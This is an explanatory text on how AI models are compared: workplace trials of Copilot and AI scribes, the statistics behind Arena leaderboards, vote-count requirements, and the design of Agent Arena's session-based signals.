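The UK government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot were larger but produced weaker evidence. Copilot is a large language model assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 staff in 12 public organisations who had licences from October to December 2024. It reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would amount to 13 working days a year.

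That figure comes from one survey question asked near the end of the trial. 7,115 users estimated how much time they saved on an average day by picking from ranges that went from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. Users had no way to report that Copilot had slowed them down, so the average couldn't fall below zero.

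Respondents also seem to have been keener users than those who didn't answer. Only 2% of respondents said they hadn't used Copilot, while usage records showed that about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't answer had saved no time, the average across all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, but the survey can't rule it out.

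The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the wider trial, collected more detail from its own 1,000 licence holders. About 70% were volunteers and the rest were picked at random, according to the department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department asked them to keep a diary for a week, recording each task for which they used Copilot and estimating how long it would have taken without it. The diary therefore excluded tasks done without Copilot, such as an email that someone wrote unaided because they expected Copilot to be useless. The 1,424 recorded tasks represent the work for which staff chose to use Copilot, not the department's work as a whole.

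Choosing some staff at random helped less than it might have, because many of them didn't respond. Only 18% of the 300 usable diaries came from this group, or roughly 54 from about 300 randomly chosen staff, compared with 246 from about 700 volunteers. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, but it could compare only those who had filled in the diary.

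The analysts made one valuable correction by counting time as lost if someone discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. This changed the average for generating images from 1.5 hours saved to 0.5 hours lost, and cut the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and a second analyst marked their work without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, while the others took over 41, and their summaries were more accurate. In Excel, Copilot users took 25 minutes instead of about 20 and scored lower for accuracy (1.5 against 2.7 out of 5). In PowerPoint, they finished nearly eight minutes sooner but scored 1.5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. So few people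 took part that differences in skill could explain any of these gaps. Even so, the Excel result is a reason to doubt the time savings that staff had reported for data analysis.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey responses from 1,716 staff with a licence and 2,535 without one. After adjusting for differences in age, job and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day over eight routine tasks. But staff had received licences by volunteering or through managers and colleagues, and nobody had measured their work beforehand. All the results were again self-reported.

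The estimate of 19 minutes is more credible than 26 because it takes account of people without Copilot, but the evidence doesn't show that either is a measured saving. In this department, 77% of users said they were extremely interested in keeping their licence. They may have expected a favourable evaluation to help them keep it, which would be a reason to answer generously.

Some users at the Department for Business and Trade weren't sure what confidentiality rules allowed them to enter into Copilot, so they avoided using it for material that might have been sensitive. The trial therefore produced less evidence about sensitive work, even though workplace trials are one of the few ways to test AI models on it.

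None of these trials compared Copilot with another assistant. Organisations could use the same survey to ask users of two assistants how much time each saves, but users would have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, which would add error to both answers. Timing both groups on the same tasks would be a better test.

### One AI scribe against another

AI scribes, which record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note, have gone through more rigorous trials. Hospitals' record systems log how long doctors spend on notes, so researchers don't have to rely on doctors' memories. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one US medical group, the logs showed that doctors saved 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most doctors reported saving hours each week on records outside clinic time. Exaggeration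 can't explain the whole gap, because the two measures cover different parts of the day, though METR has found a similar gap among programmers. The logged figure may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers calculated it only for the 45 of 79 participants who used the scribe most.

A comparison group can make a large part of such a saving disappear. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes. Over the same period, the time of physicians without a scribe fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. If the users would have improved as much as their colleagues anyway, the scribe saved

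(5.3 − 4.8) − (5.0 − 4.7) = 0.2 minutes

or 12 seconds per visit.

Doctors can also distort the comparison by choosing when to use the tool. In a Stanford study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, emergency physicians decided at each visit whether to turn the scribe on, so visits with the scribe may have been harder or easier than those without it.

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) avoided this problem by assigning doctors at random. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. They balanced the groups by burnout, clinic days per week and time spent on notes. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the trial covered about 72,000 visits, and Nabla's users spent nearly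 10% less time on documentation than the group without a scribe.

All three groups worked for the same health system over the same period, so the two products' effects are measured against the same baseline. The 10% figure compares Nabla with no scribe, so it doesn't show on its own that Nabla beats DAX. Showing that one product is better would require the difference between the two and its margin of error. Even then, the result would apply to whole products, each of which combines speech recognition, a language model and a note layout.

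In a post reproduced by OncoDaily, Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health summarised the first two randomised trials of scribes in the journal *NEJM AI*. Across two centres and three products (DAX, Nabla and Abridge), the scribes saved 7 to 22 minutes a day. He cautioned that some of these figures may be too high because of how the record software measures time. They also can't be used to rank all three products, because Abridge wasn't in the UCLA trial and any difference between it and the other two could be due to the hospital.

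Hospitals might also care about outcomes other than time. UW Health in Wisconsin randomised 66 practitioners and, according to Consultant360, those with an AI scribe became less exhausted but not significantly more fulfilled at work. The researchers also checked for changes in the software's performance during the trial and found none. UW Health announced in *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* that it had published its trial procedures for other health systems to use. These could help hospitals that have the patients and records for a trial but lack the experience to design one.

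### Whether a local result transfers

Random assignment doesn't make the organisation running a trial typical of others. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and automatic reminders since about 2019, and had staff who could rewrite prompts and coach clinicians. A clinic without these might gain less from the same model. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* warns that a short study at one academic centre may not apply to other settings.

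The size of an effect depends on how much room there is for improvement. Penda's 13% reduction in treatment errors avoided about 7 errors per 100 visits because more than half of the visits in the other group contained one. In a clinic where only 20% of visits contained an error, the same relative reduction would avoid between 2 and 3 per 100, and the drawbacks of longer visits might then outweigh the benefit. The relative reduction might also be smaller, since a clinic with fewer errors may have already eliminated the ones that a model catches easily.

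Models also change faster than organisations can evaluate them. When Korom and colleagues published their results in July 2025, they considered GPT-4o less capable than models OpenAI had since released. A newer model might catch more errors but answer more slowly or raise more false alarms, so its results could be better or worse than Penda's figures for GPT-4o.

The difference between two models may transfer to a second organisation somewhat better than the uplift from either. If both models are used through the same interface, by the same staff with the same training, an organisation that is bad at introducing software will probably get less from both. The difference no longer transfers better if the models are good at different things and the second organisation does a different mix of work.

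Another organisation's trial is most useful for deciding what to test. A hospital that reads Penda's results should measure how quickly the tool responds and how often clinicians act on its warnings. Before the tool affects any patient's care, the hospital can also run it silently on real visits, as Penda did, to see how many warnings its own clinicians would receive.

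## How users' blind votes become a model ranking

A public arena usually records only which of two answers a visitor preferred, whereas a hospital can count the errors in its discharge letters. To produce a ranking, the arena has to combine votes from people who asked different questions, saw different pairs of models and wanted different things from an answer.

### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor to Arena might ask for a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie, mark both as bad, or continue the conversation until one model seems better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for a choice between two answers because it is hard to get many different people to score answers by the same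 standard. They also left the prompt box empty to encourage a variety of questions.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor cast it before seeing the models' names, and the site draws a new pair of models after every vote. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. The average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so most votes came after a single reply from each model.

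Arena discards some votes before it calculates the ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, limiting repeats of the most common prompts removes about 10% of votes. Another filter removes less than 4% by excluding conversations in which the visitor tried to identify the model. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded people whose voting patterns suggest that they choose arbitrarily.

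Votes can be biased even when the models' names are hidden. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its chats with a single model into contests between two. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they shared a developer with the model that had written the earlier replies, perhaps because their answers fitted the conversation better. Arena now estimates both effects and adjusts the scores for them.

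### From votes to scores

A model's share of wins isn't a fair score, because a model that meets weak opponents will win more often. Bradley–Terry scores allow for the strength of the opponent. If R_A and R_B are the scores of two models, the predicted chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half of the contests between them. A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64%, and one with a lead of 400 points should win 91%. Adding the same number to every score changes none of these predictions, so a score of 1,500 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

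A computer searches for the set of scores that would have made the actual votes most likely. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 60 of 100. Each result corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so A finishes about 141 points ahead of C even if voters never compared the two directly. The formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time.

If A and C are compared directly and each wins 50 of 100 votes, no set of scores can match all three results. The best fit puts A about 23 points above B, and B about 23 points above C. It predicts that A will beat B 53% of the time, though A won 60% of those votes, and that A will beat C 57% of the time, though A won only 50%. Results like these can occur if the models are good at different things, which a single score for each model can't show.

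The formula also has no separate outcome for ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Arena's method that counts a tie as half a win for each model. A predicted win rate of 60% can therefore include many contests in which the voter had no preference.

Chatbot Arena originally used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Elo adjusts both players' ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of the games. This makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline, but less so for a model that stays the same. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, announced a switch to Bradley–Terry scores because they were more stable and allowed more precise margins of error. People still often call the results Elo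 scores.

The University of Michigan (2025) reported on a comparison of rating systems in which Bradley–Terry scores were accurate only if each model had taken part in a similar number of contests. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system used in competitive video games, gave the most consistent results when the number of contests varied between models.

In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to votes on models that had appeared less often. This stops the most frequently shown models from dominating the calculation, but it can't replace missing votes. Arena acknowledged that the change also widened the margins of error.

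### Scores with a margin of error

Windsurf's programming tool had its own arena for five months. Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) contains the final scores, dated 30 June 2026. (Cognition is the company behind Windsurf.) Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 1,098 points and Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 1,081. From the formula,

P(Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5) = 1/(1 + 10^((1081 − 1098)/400)) ≈ 0.524

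In 1,000 contests, users would be expected to prefer the newer model 524 times and the older one 476 times. A programmer who switched between them might never notice the difference.

The difference might not exist at all. Cognition gave 95% intervals of plus or minus 14 points for Opus 4.6 and 19 for Opus 4.5. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin for the gap between them is

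√(14² + 19²) ≈ 24 points

The true gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 7 points in favour of the older model to 41 points in favour of the newer one, which corresponds to a win rate for Opus 4.6 of about 49% to 56%.

It would take about 1,600 direct votes between the two models to settle the matter, assuming that Opus 4.6 won exactly 52.4% of them. The 95% margin for a win rate near one half is 1.96 × 0.5/√n, where n is the number of votes. For the interval to exclude 50%, this margin must be smaller than 0.0244, so

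n > (1.96 × 0.5/0.0244)² ≈ 1,600

An arena may need fewer direct votes than this, because its ranking also uses each model's comparisons with other models. But it needs more if a few people cast many of the votes, just as a hospital needs more letters if a few doctors write most of them.

To show this uncertainty, Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Kimi K2.6 placed fifth of 13 in Windsurf's final ranking, with 1,028 points, plus or minus 65. Under Arena's rule, its rank spread would be 1st to 11th.

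More votes narrow the interval, but with diminishing returns. In one edition of Arena's text ranking, the leading model had a margin of error of 10 points from 4,273 votes. Another model had almost twenty times as many votes (84,375), but its margin was only about two-thirds smaller, at 3 points.

These intervals account only for the chance error that comes from collecting a limited number of votes. A score with a narrow interval can still be a poor guide for a buyer if the buyer's staff differ from the voters or use different prompts, or if the developer entered the luckiest of several private variants.

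### What a vote rewards

The visitor who asked for an email to a landlord can easily judge its tone and length. If they also ask how many days the landlord has to repair the boiler, they may not know whether the answer is right, and could vote for a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one. Programmers can run the code they receive, but may still miss a security flaw that doesn't stop the code from working.

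Votes also reward presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate this from the content of an answer. They added the length of the answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation, in effect replacing the gap R_A − R_B with

R_A − R_B + g × (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B)

L_A and L_B are the lengths of the two answers, and g is the advantage of a longer answer. The computer estimates both g and the scores from the votes. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The fraction is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. Li and colleagues added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, and found that length had by far the largest effect.

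These adjustments, known as style control, changed the ranking considerably. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. The small models' drop suggests that part of their earlier success came from long, well-formatted answers.

Style control can also overcorrect. If a model's answers are longer because they include explanations that make them more useful, the adjustment may remove credit the model deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate length from quality when the two go together. A randomised experiment could separate them by showing some voters a shortened version of the same answer.

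LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji count and how positive or negative an answer sounds. The best adjustment may differ between kinds of task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of models that search the web, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. Developers can adapt a model to voters' tastes, as the customised version of Llama 4 showed, and an arena can adjust only for the tastes it measures.

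### Arena's factuality adjustment

In July 2026, Arena introduced an adjustment for false statements. Arena takes a random sample of contests and uses AI to extract the individual claims from each answer. It keeps only claims that can be checked on the web, such as "the current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "the current president is doing a good job". Other AI systems then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true.

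The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality contest, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits scores to both users' votes and the factuality results, usually giving 75% of the weight to votes and 25% to factuality. A model can't reach the top by refusing to answer, because users would vote against it. The ordinary ranking doesn't include this adjustment, which users have to switch on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

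Arena checked more than two million claims from about 170,000 contests and judged 87% of those in its text ranking to be true. Models that users preferred were only slightly more likely to be accurate, so votes alone are weak evidence of accuracy. As Arena gave factuality more weight, scores generally held or rose for models from OpenAI and xAI, and held or fell for those from Anthropic and Google. Scores for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

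When only one of the two answers contains claims that can be checked, the adjustment treats the factuality contest as a tie if those claims are mostly true and as a loss for that answer if they are mostly false. This discourages confident errors but gives no credit to a model that answers a question its opponent avoided, so that credit has to come from the users' votes.

Averaging also gives every error the same weight, however serious. An answer with nine true claims and a dangerous drug dose could score higher than one with eight true claims and two wrong dates. An AI system that searches the web can't check a claim about a firm's private contract or a patient's history, so the adjustment does little to measure accuracy on that kind of work.

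### Windsurf Arena Mode

Public arenas also remove speed from the comparison by holding back the faster answer until the slower one is ready. Windsurf's Arena Mode, launched on 30 January 2026, takes the opposite approach. Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) criticises web arenas for testing models without the user's own code and tools, and for giving fast models no credit for their speed.

A programmer who switched on Arena Mode typed a request as usual, such as to find a bug. Windsurf then started two agents, models that can carry out a series of steps such as reading files and running commands. Both agents worked on the programmer's own code, with their names hidden. The programmer could choose which models to compare or let Windsurf draw them from a "fast" or a "smart" group, and could send further instructions to both agents or to each one separately.

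When the programmer picked a winner, its work replaced the loser's and became the starting point for the next request. This gave programmers a good reason to vote honestly, since they had to continue with the work they chose. Each vote counted towards both a personal and a public ranking. Arena Mode was free for the first week, after which Cognition planned to charge the price of one agent for running two.

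Programmers could vote as soon as one agent had finished, so if the faster agent's work was good enough, they could accept it without seeing the slower agent's result. Such a vote shows only that the programmer didn't want to wait, not which agent would have done the better work. The difference in speed may also have helped some regular users guess which model was which.

Windsurf collected 40,000 votes in a week, according to Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, and several small, fast models beat larger ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast beat Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro also did better on its low setting, which gives it less time to reason, than on its high one, and GPT-5.2 did better on low than on medium. One of Windsurf's product managers concluded that "the people want speed".

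Cognition's own model, SWE-1.5, beat Claude Haiku. Cognition admitted that this might look suspicious, and pointed out that it had published the margins of error and used Arena's ranking method, which LMArena had released as open-source software. But the method only turns votes into scores. Cognition had also decided when people could vote, and its rule favoured fast models like SWE-1.5, whose main selling point was speed. The rule may well suit programmers, who lose time waiting, but Cognition could have made the result more convincing by publishing separate scores for votes cast after both agents had finished.

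Some of the early surprises had faded by the final ranking in June. Claude Haiku 4.5 led GPT-5.2 by only 4 points, which predicts a win rate of 50.6%. Grok Code Fast was last of the 13 models, and GPT-5.3-Codex Spark, another model built for speed, was second to last. Larger Claude models took the first three places. No Cognition model appeared in the final ranking, and the company noted that it had never included some tiers of models. It also stopped maintaining the ranking, so it doesn't cover models released since.

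The Windsurf ranking differed from those of web arenas, but the published data don't show why. Windsurf let people vote early, its tasks came from real programming projects, and its users had chosen a particular programming tool. A fast model might have done well because nobody had to wait for it, because many of the tasks were easy, or because Windsurf's users like to work in short steps. Cognition believed speed was the most important reason, but it didn't publish results by type of task or user.

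The results for different settings of the same model are the best evidence for Cognition's explanation, because the tasks and users came from the same arena. But they aren't conclusive, since a model that spends less time reasoning may also write shorter answers or make simpler changes to the code. Windsurf could have tested the effect of speed by holding back the faster agent's work in a random half of contests. If small models had won less often in that half, the difference would have measured how much their speed helped them. To measure the effects of the tasks and the users, Windsurf would have had to compare results for similar tasks and for similar users in both kinds of arena.

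### How a few votes can change first place

When two leading models have almost the same score, a few votes can decide which ranks first. Huang and colleagues looked for the fewest votes they could remove from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes to change the leader. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores. Removing two votes, or 0.003%, made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

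In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets like these strongly affect Bradley–Terry scores. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, suggests that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention. They may also have had good reasons that nobody else can see.

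Other rankings were also fragile. Huang and colleagues could change the leader among models that interpret images by removing 28 of 29,845 votes, and among models that search the web by removing 61 of 24,469. MT-Bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much more stable. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions may explain this, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead.

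A ranking can be this fragile even without careless voting. Huang and colleagues applied the same test to professional basketball, where scores decide who wins, and could change the top team by removing 17 of 109,892 games. Both rankings are fragile mainly because the best competitors are closely matched.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing three carefully chosen votes changed the leader in the same Chatbot Arena data. Changing randomly chosen votes barely affected the overall order, so accidental errors are unlikely to have the same effect as a deliberate search for the most influential votes. In a stricter test, a lower-ranked model had to overtake a higher one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across several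 datasets.

The two versions of GPT-4 were therefore close to tied, and it would have been a mistake to choose one over the other because of its rank. But the result doesn't show that the whole ranking was arbitrary, that the model in 43rd place might have been the best, or that anyone had manipulated the votes.

Someone could gain from manipulating Arena's ranking. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few hundred fake votes, among 1.7 million, could significantly change the top of the ranking. An attacker can't delete other people's votes, but may be able to recognise a model by its style and vote for it repeatedly. Arena's filter for unusual voting patterns should make this harder, although outsiders can't easily tell how much manipulation it catches.

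### How many votes a close comparison needs

The 1,600 votes in the Windsurf example would be enough only if the result came out exactly as predicted. By chance, Opus 4.6 would win less than 52.4% of the votes about half the time, and the interval would then include 50%. An organiser who wants a better chance of detecting the difference needs more votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for a 90% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level:

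n ≈ 2.63/d²

Here d is the difference between the true win rate and one half. For a win rate of 52.4%, d is 0.0244 and n is about 4,400. Halving the difference between two models quadruples the number of votes needed, as the table shows.

| True win rate of the better model | Gap in Bradley–Terry scores | Votes for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 66 |
| 60% | 70 | 263 |
| 55% | 35 | 1,052 |
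| 52.4% | 17 | about 4,400 |
| 51% | 7 | 26,300 |

These figures leave out ties, so a trial in which a third of the votes are ties would need half as many votes again.

Lee examined pairs of models in Chatbot Arena, counting only pairs with at least 200 votes that picked a winner. In 17.6% of these pairs, the better model won no more than 60% of the time. In an arena for programming, 41% of pairs were this close, even though users could run the code. Most of the Chatbot Arena pairs were easy to separate, but a buyer is more likely to be choosing between two of the best models, which are often close.

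Choosing which prompts get more votes usually doesn't help, according to Lee, because many kinds of prompt each provide a little evidence. It can help if the models differ clearly on only a few kinds. A carefully chosen set of questions can also reduce the variation between prompts, but the results then apply to those questions rather than to everything users ask.

In July 2026, Arena began using an automated system to estimate new models' scores before enough people have voted. AI judges can provide any number of judgements, but more judgements don't remove a bias the judges share. Arena reported in September that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose them.

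A small trial can still detect a large difference. If the true win rate was about 66%, the firm with 100 tasks would have a 90% chance of detecting a difference by giving every task to both models and asking its staff to vote. A 50-50 vote wouldn't show that the models were equally good, because the 95% interval would run from about 40% to 60%. To narrow it to between 48% and 52%, the firm would need about 2,400 votes, or two years' work.

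## Comparing models across users' working sessions

A paired vote works well when a user can read both answers in a minute or two. But an agent may work for half an hour, change dozens of files and need several corrections, and few people want to supervise two agents doing the same job. Windsurf asked programmers to do this. An organiser can instead assign each session to one randomly chosen model and compare average results over many sessions. Users then work without having to compare models, while the organiser records what they and the computer do.

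Arena introduced a ranking of this kind, Agent Arena, on 4 June 2026. It covers Agent Mode, in which a visitor gives an agent a job, such as building a website, and the agent searches the web, writes files and runs commands to complete it. Arena (2026) calls its method "causal tracing", but it is essentially a randomised trial with dozens of models instead of two. The ranking compares orchestrators, the models that control which tools an agent uses. The June version varied only the orchestrator, but Arena could also vary other parts of the agent at random, such as its instructions or its image generator, and measure the effect of each from the same sessions.

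### From a session to a score

When a visitor starts a session, Arena picks a model at random and hides its name. It doesn't reveal the name even after the visitor has given feedback, according to *How to use Agent Mode on Arena* (Arena, 2026). Visitors therefore can't save their hardest jobs for a favourite model.

The same model normally handles the whole session, but Arena may switch to another if a response seems likely to fail and leave the session unusable. If Arena then credits the whole session to the first model, that model benefits from its replacement's work. If Arena leaves the session out, the first model's record is missing one of its worst results. Counting each switch as a failure of the first model would avoid both problems, but the help page doesn't state which rule Arena follows.

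Arena originally scored the sessions on five signals. One concerns bash, a program that lets an agent operate a computer by typing commands.

| Signal | What Arena measures | Tasks that produce an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final press of the approve or disapprove button | Those on which the user presses a button |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether praise ("looks great") outnumbers complaints ("this is broken") | Those on which the user praises or complains, and possibly the rest |
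| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's response to a correction | Those on which the user corrects the agent |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needs after one fails through its own mistake, with an extra penalty for giving up | Those on which the agent makes such a mistake |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | All |

For each signal, Arena compares a model with a baseline, usually a uniform mix in which every model handles an equal share of sessions. If there were only three models and they completed 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks, the mix would complete 60%, so their effects would be +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Someone who replaced a randomly chosen model with the best one could expect ten more completed tasks in every hundred.

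The calculation has to allow for models that appear more often than others. If the best model handled 600 of 1,000 sessions, the second 300 and the third 100, the plain average would be

0.6 × 70% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 65%

and the effects would wrongly come out as +5, −5 and −15. Arena corrects this with a weighted average. In the standard form of the calculation, each session has the weight

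w = (1/K)/p

where K is the number of models and p is the probability with which the site picked that session's model. Here the weights are 0.56, 1.11 and 3.33. The baseline is then the sum of the weighted outcomes divided by the sum of the weights, which gives 60% again. The correction moves all three scores by the same five points, so it doesn't change their order.

Weighting sessions can change how models rank if the probability of being assigned each model varies over time. Suppose two equally good models each complete 80% of tasks in an easy week and 60% in a hard week, with 1,000 sessions per week. The site gives the first model half the sessions in the easy week but only 10% in the hard one, and the second model handles the rest. The first model completes 460 of its 600 tasks, or 77%, and the second completes 940 of its 1,400, or 67%. If each session is weighted by the inverse of its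 model's assignment probability that week, both weeks count equally for both models, and each model scores 70%.

Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, because new models keep joining. A new model changes the baseline for the others. If a fourth model completed 80% of its tasks, the average in the first example would rise to 65%, and the original three models' scores would drop to +5, −5 and −15 without the models performing any worse. The difference between two models' scores on the same day is therefore more informative than the change in one model's score between June and August.

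The overall score in the original ranking was the simple average of the five effects. On 13 August 2026, when the ranking covered 49 models and almost 1.8 million sessions, Arena (2026) put Claude Opus 5 first among the models that offered the best performance for their cost, with +12.19 points at $1.78 per task. GPT-5.5, on its "high" setting, scored +7.73 at $0.74. These costs came from actual sessions, where Arena found that some models with lower list prices cost more because they took more steps or needed more messages from the user.

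The overall score is an equally weighted average of five signals, so a score of +12.19 doesn't mean that a model completed 12% more tasks. A model whose task completion rate was 10 points above average, and which was average on the other four signals, would score +2. So would one that called nonexistent tools 10 points less often than average and was average on the rest. Most buyers would prefer the first. Equal weighting also gives more influence to signals on which models differ widely. If models are 30 points apart on bash recovery but only 3 points apart on confirmed success, bash recovery will largely determine the ranking.

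Comparing separate sessions takes a lot of data, because one model may get a simple question while the other gets a broken website. Detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 57% takes about 4,200 tasks per model, by the formula used for the hospital's letters. If only one user in five presses a button, the number rises to about 21,000. Public platforms can collect that many, but the firm with 100 tasks a month would do better to give both models the same tasks.

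### Which work the ranking represents

Arena published the mix of tasks for one week, in which users brought 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions.

| Type of task | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 17.5% |
| Research and lookup | 10.8% |
| Planning and brainstorming | 10.6% |
| Images and video | 10.2% |
| Creating documents | 9.1% |
| Debugging code | 8.9% |
| Other | 32.9% |

Many of these sessions involved substantial work. The average session involved about 16.5 tool uses, and users downloaded files from their workspaces more than 50,000 times. Among the heaviest sessions, Arena found an autopilot for an underwater vehicle and a website with live sports TV schedules. But almost a quarter of sessions used no tools, so an ordinary chatbot could have handled them.

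Random assignment makes the comparison fair for these sessions, at least at the start, but the sessions may still differ from other people's work. An accountancy firm, for example, may have little use for a model that leads because it writes good code.

The platform's features also affect which tasks people bring. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that users could connect code stored on GitHub from 26 August, and their email, calendars and Google Drive from 27 October. People can now ask an agent to work on an existing project or sort through their messages, which was much harder in June. Since recent sessions count for more, the ranking will gradually reflect these new tasks, and a model could rise or fall even if neither it nor its competitors had changed.

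A buyer may also use a model with a different scaffold, which Arena calls a harness. In September, Arena reported on tests of 21 combinations of models and harnesses for programming. The choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar, so Agent Arena's costs may be a poor guide to what the same model would cost in another product.

Random assignment makes the comparison between models fairer on a session's first task than on later ones. The user writes the first request before seeing any of the model's work, but that work may affect what the user asks next. Suppose two models each complete 80 of 100 first tasks. Half of the first model's users are so pleased that they give it a second, harder task, and it completes 25 of those 50. The second model's users leave after one task. The first model's completion rate is then 70% (105 of 150), which looks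 worse than the second model's 80% only because its users gave it harder work. Sessions averaged only about 1.25 tasks in the week of data Arena published, so this probably affects a minority of sessions, but those may involve the most demanding users. Arena could check for this bias by also ranking the models on first tasks alone.

### Signals that exist only after something goes wrong

Steerability and bash recovery have a more serious weakness, because whether they can be measured in a session depends partly on the model. A model gets a steerability result only if a user corrects it, and a bash recovery result only if one of its commands fails. Two models that began with similar tasks may therefore end up being compared on different ones.

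Suppose two models each receive 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The strong model needs corrections only on hard tasks, while the weak one also makes careless mistakes on easy tasks but can usually fix those mistakes.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections on easy tasks | 0 | 40 |
| Successful corrections on easy tasks | 0 | 36 |
| Corrections on hard tasks | 20 | 20 |
| Successful corrections on hard tasks | 10 | 8 |
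| Share of all corrections that succeed | 50% | 73% |
| Tasks with a problem left unfixed | 10 | 16 |

The weak model scores 23 points higher on steerability than the strong model, even though it needed three times as many corrections, succeeded less often on the hard tasks and left more problems unfixed. The strong model scores lower because it made no easy mistakes that it could then fix.

More sessions wouldn't help, because a million tasks would give the same percentages with narrower margins of error. The weights wouldn't help either, because they correct for how often the site picks each model, not for how often each model makes a mistake. Comparing corrections within the same type of task would help somewhat, but "writing code" can include both hard and easy jobs.

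A better measure would give every task an outcome. Arena could report the share of tasks that end without an unresolved problem, which would be 95% for the strong model and 92% for the weak one. For bash, it could count the commands each agent wastes on its own errors, recording zero for a session without errors. The existing signals could still be useful for learning what usually happens after a mistake, but they don't measure overall quality.

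The size of the effect on Arena's original ranking is unclear. In the published week, 41.1% of sessions used bash, so at least 58.9% couldn't produce a result for bash recovery. Corrections may be more common, since Arena found that users usually hand over a whole job and then take back some control after the first response. Together, steerability and bash recovery made up 40% of the overall score.

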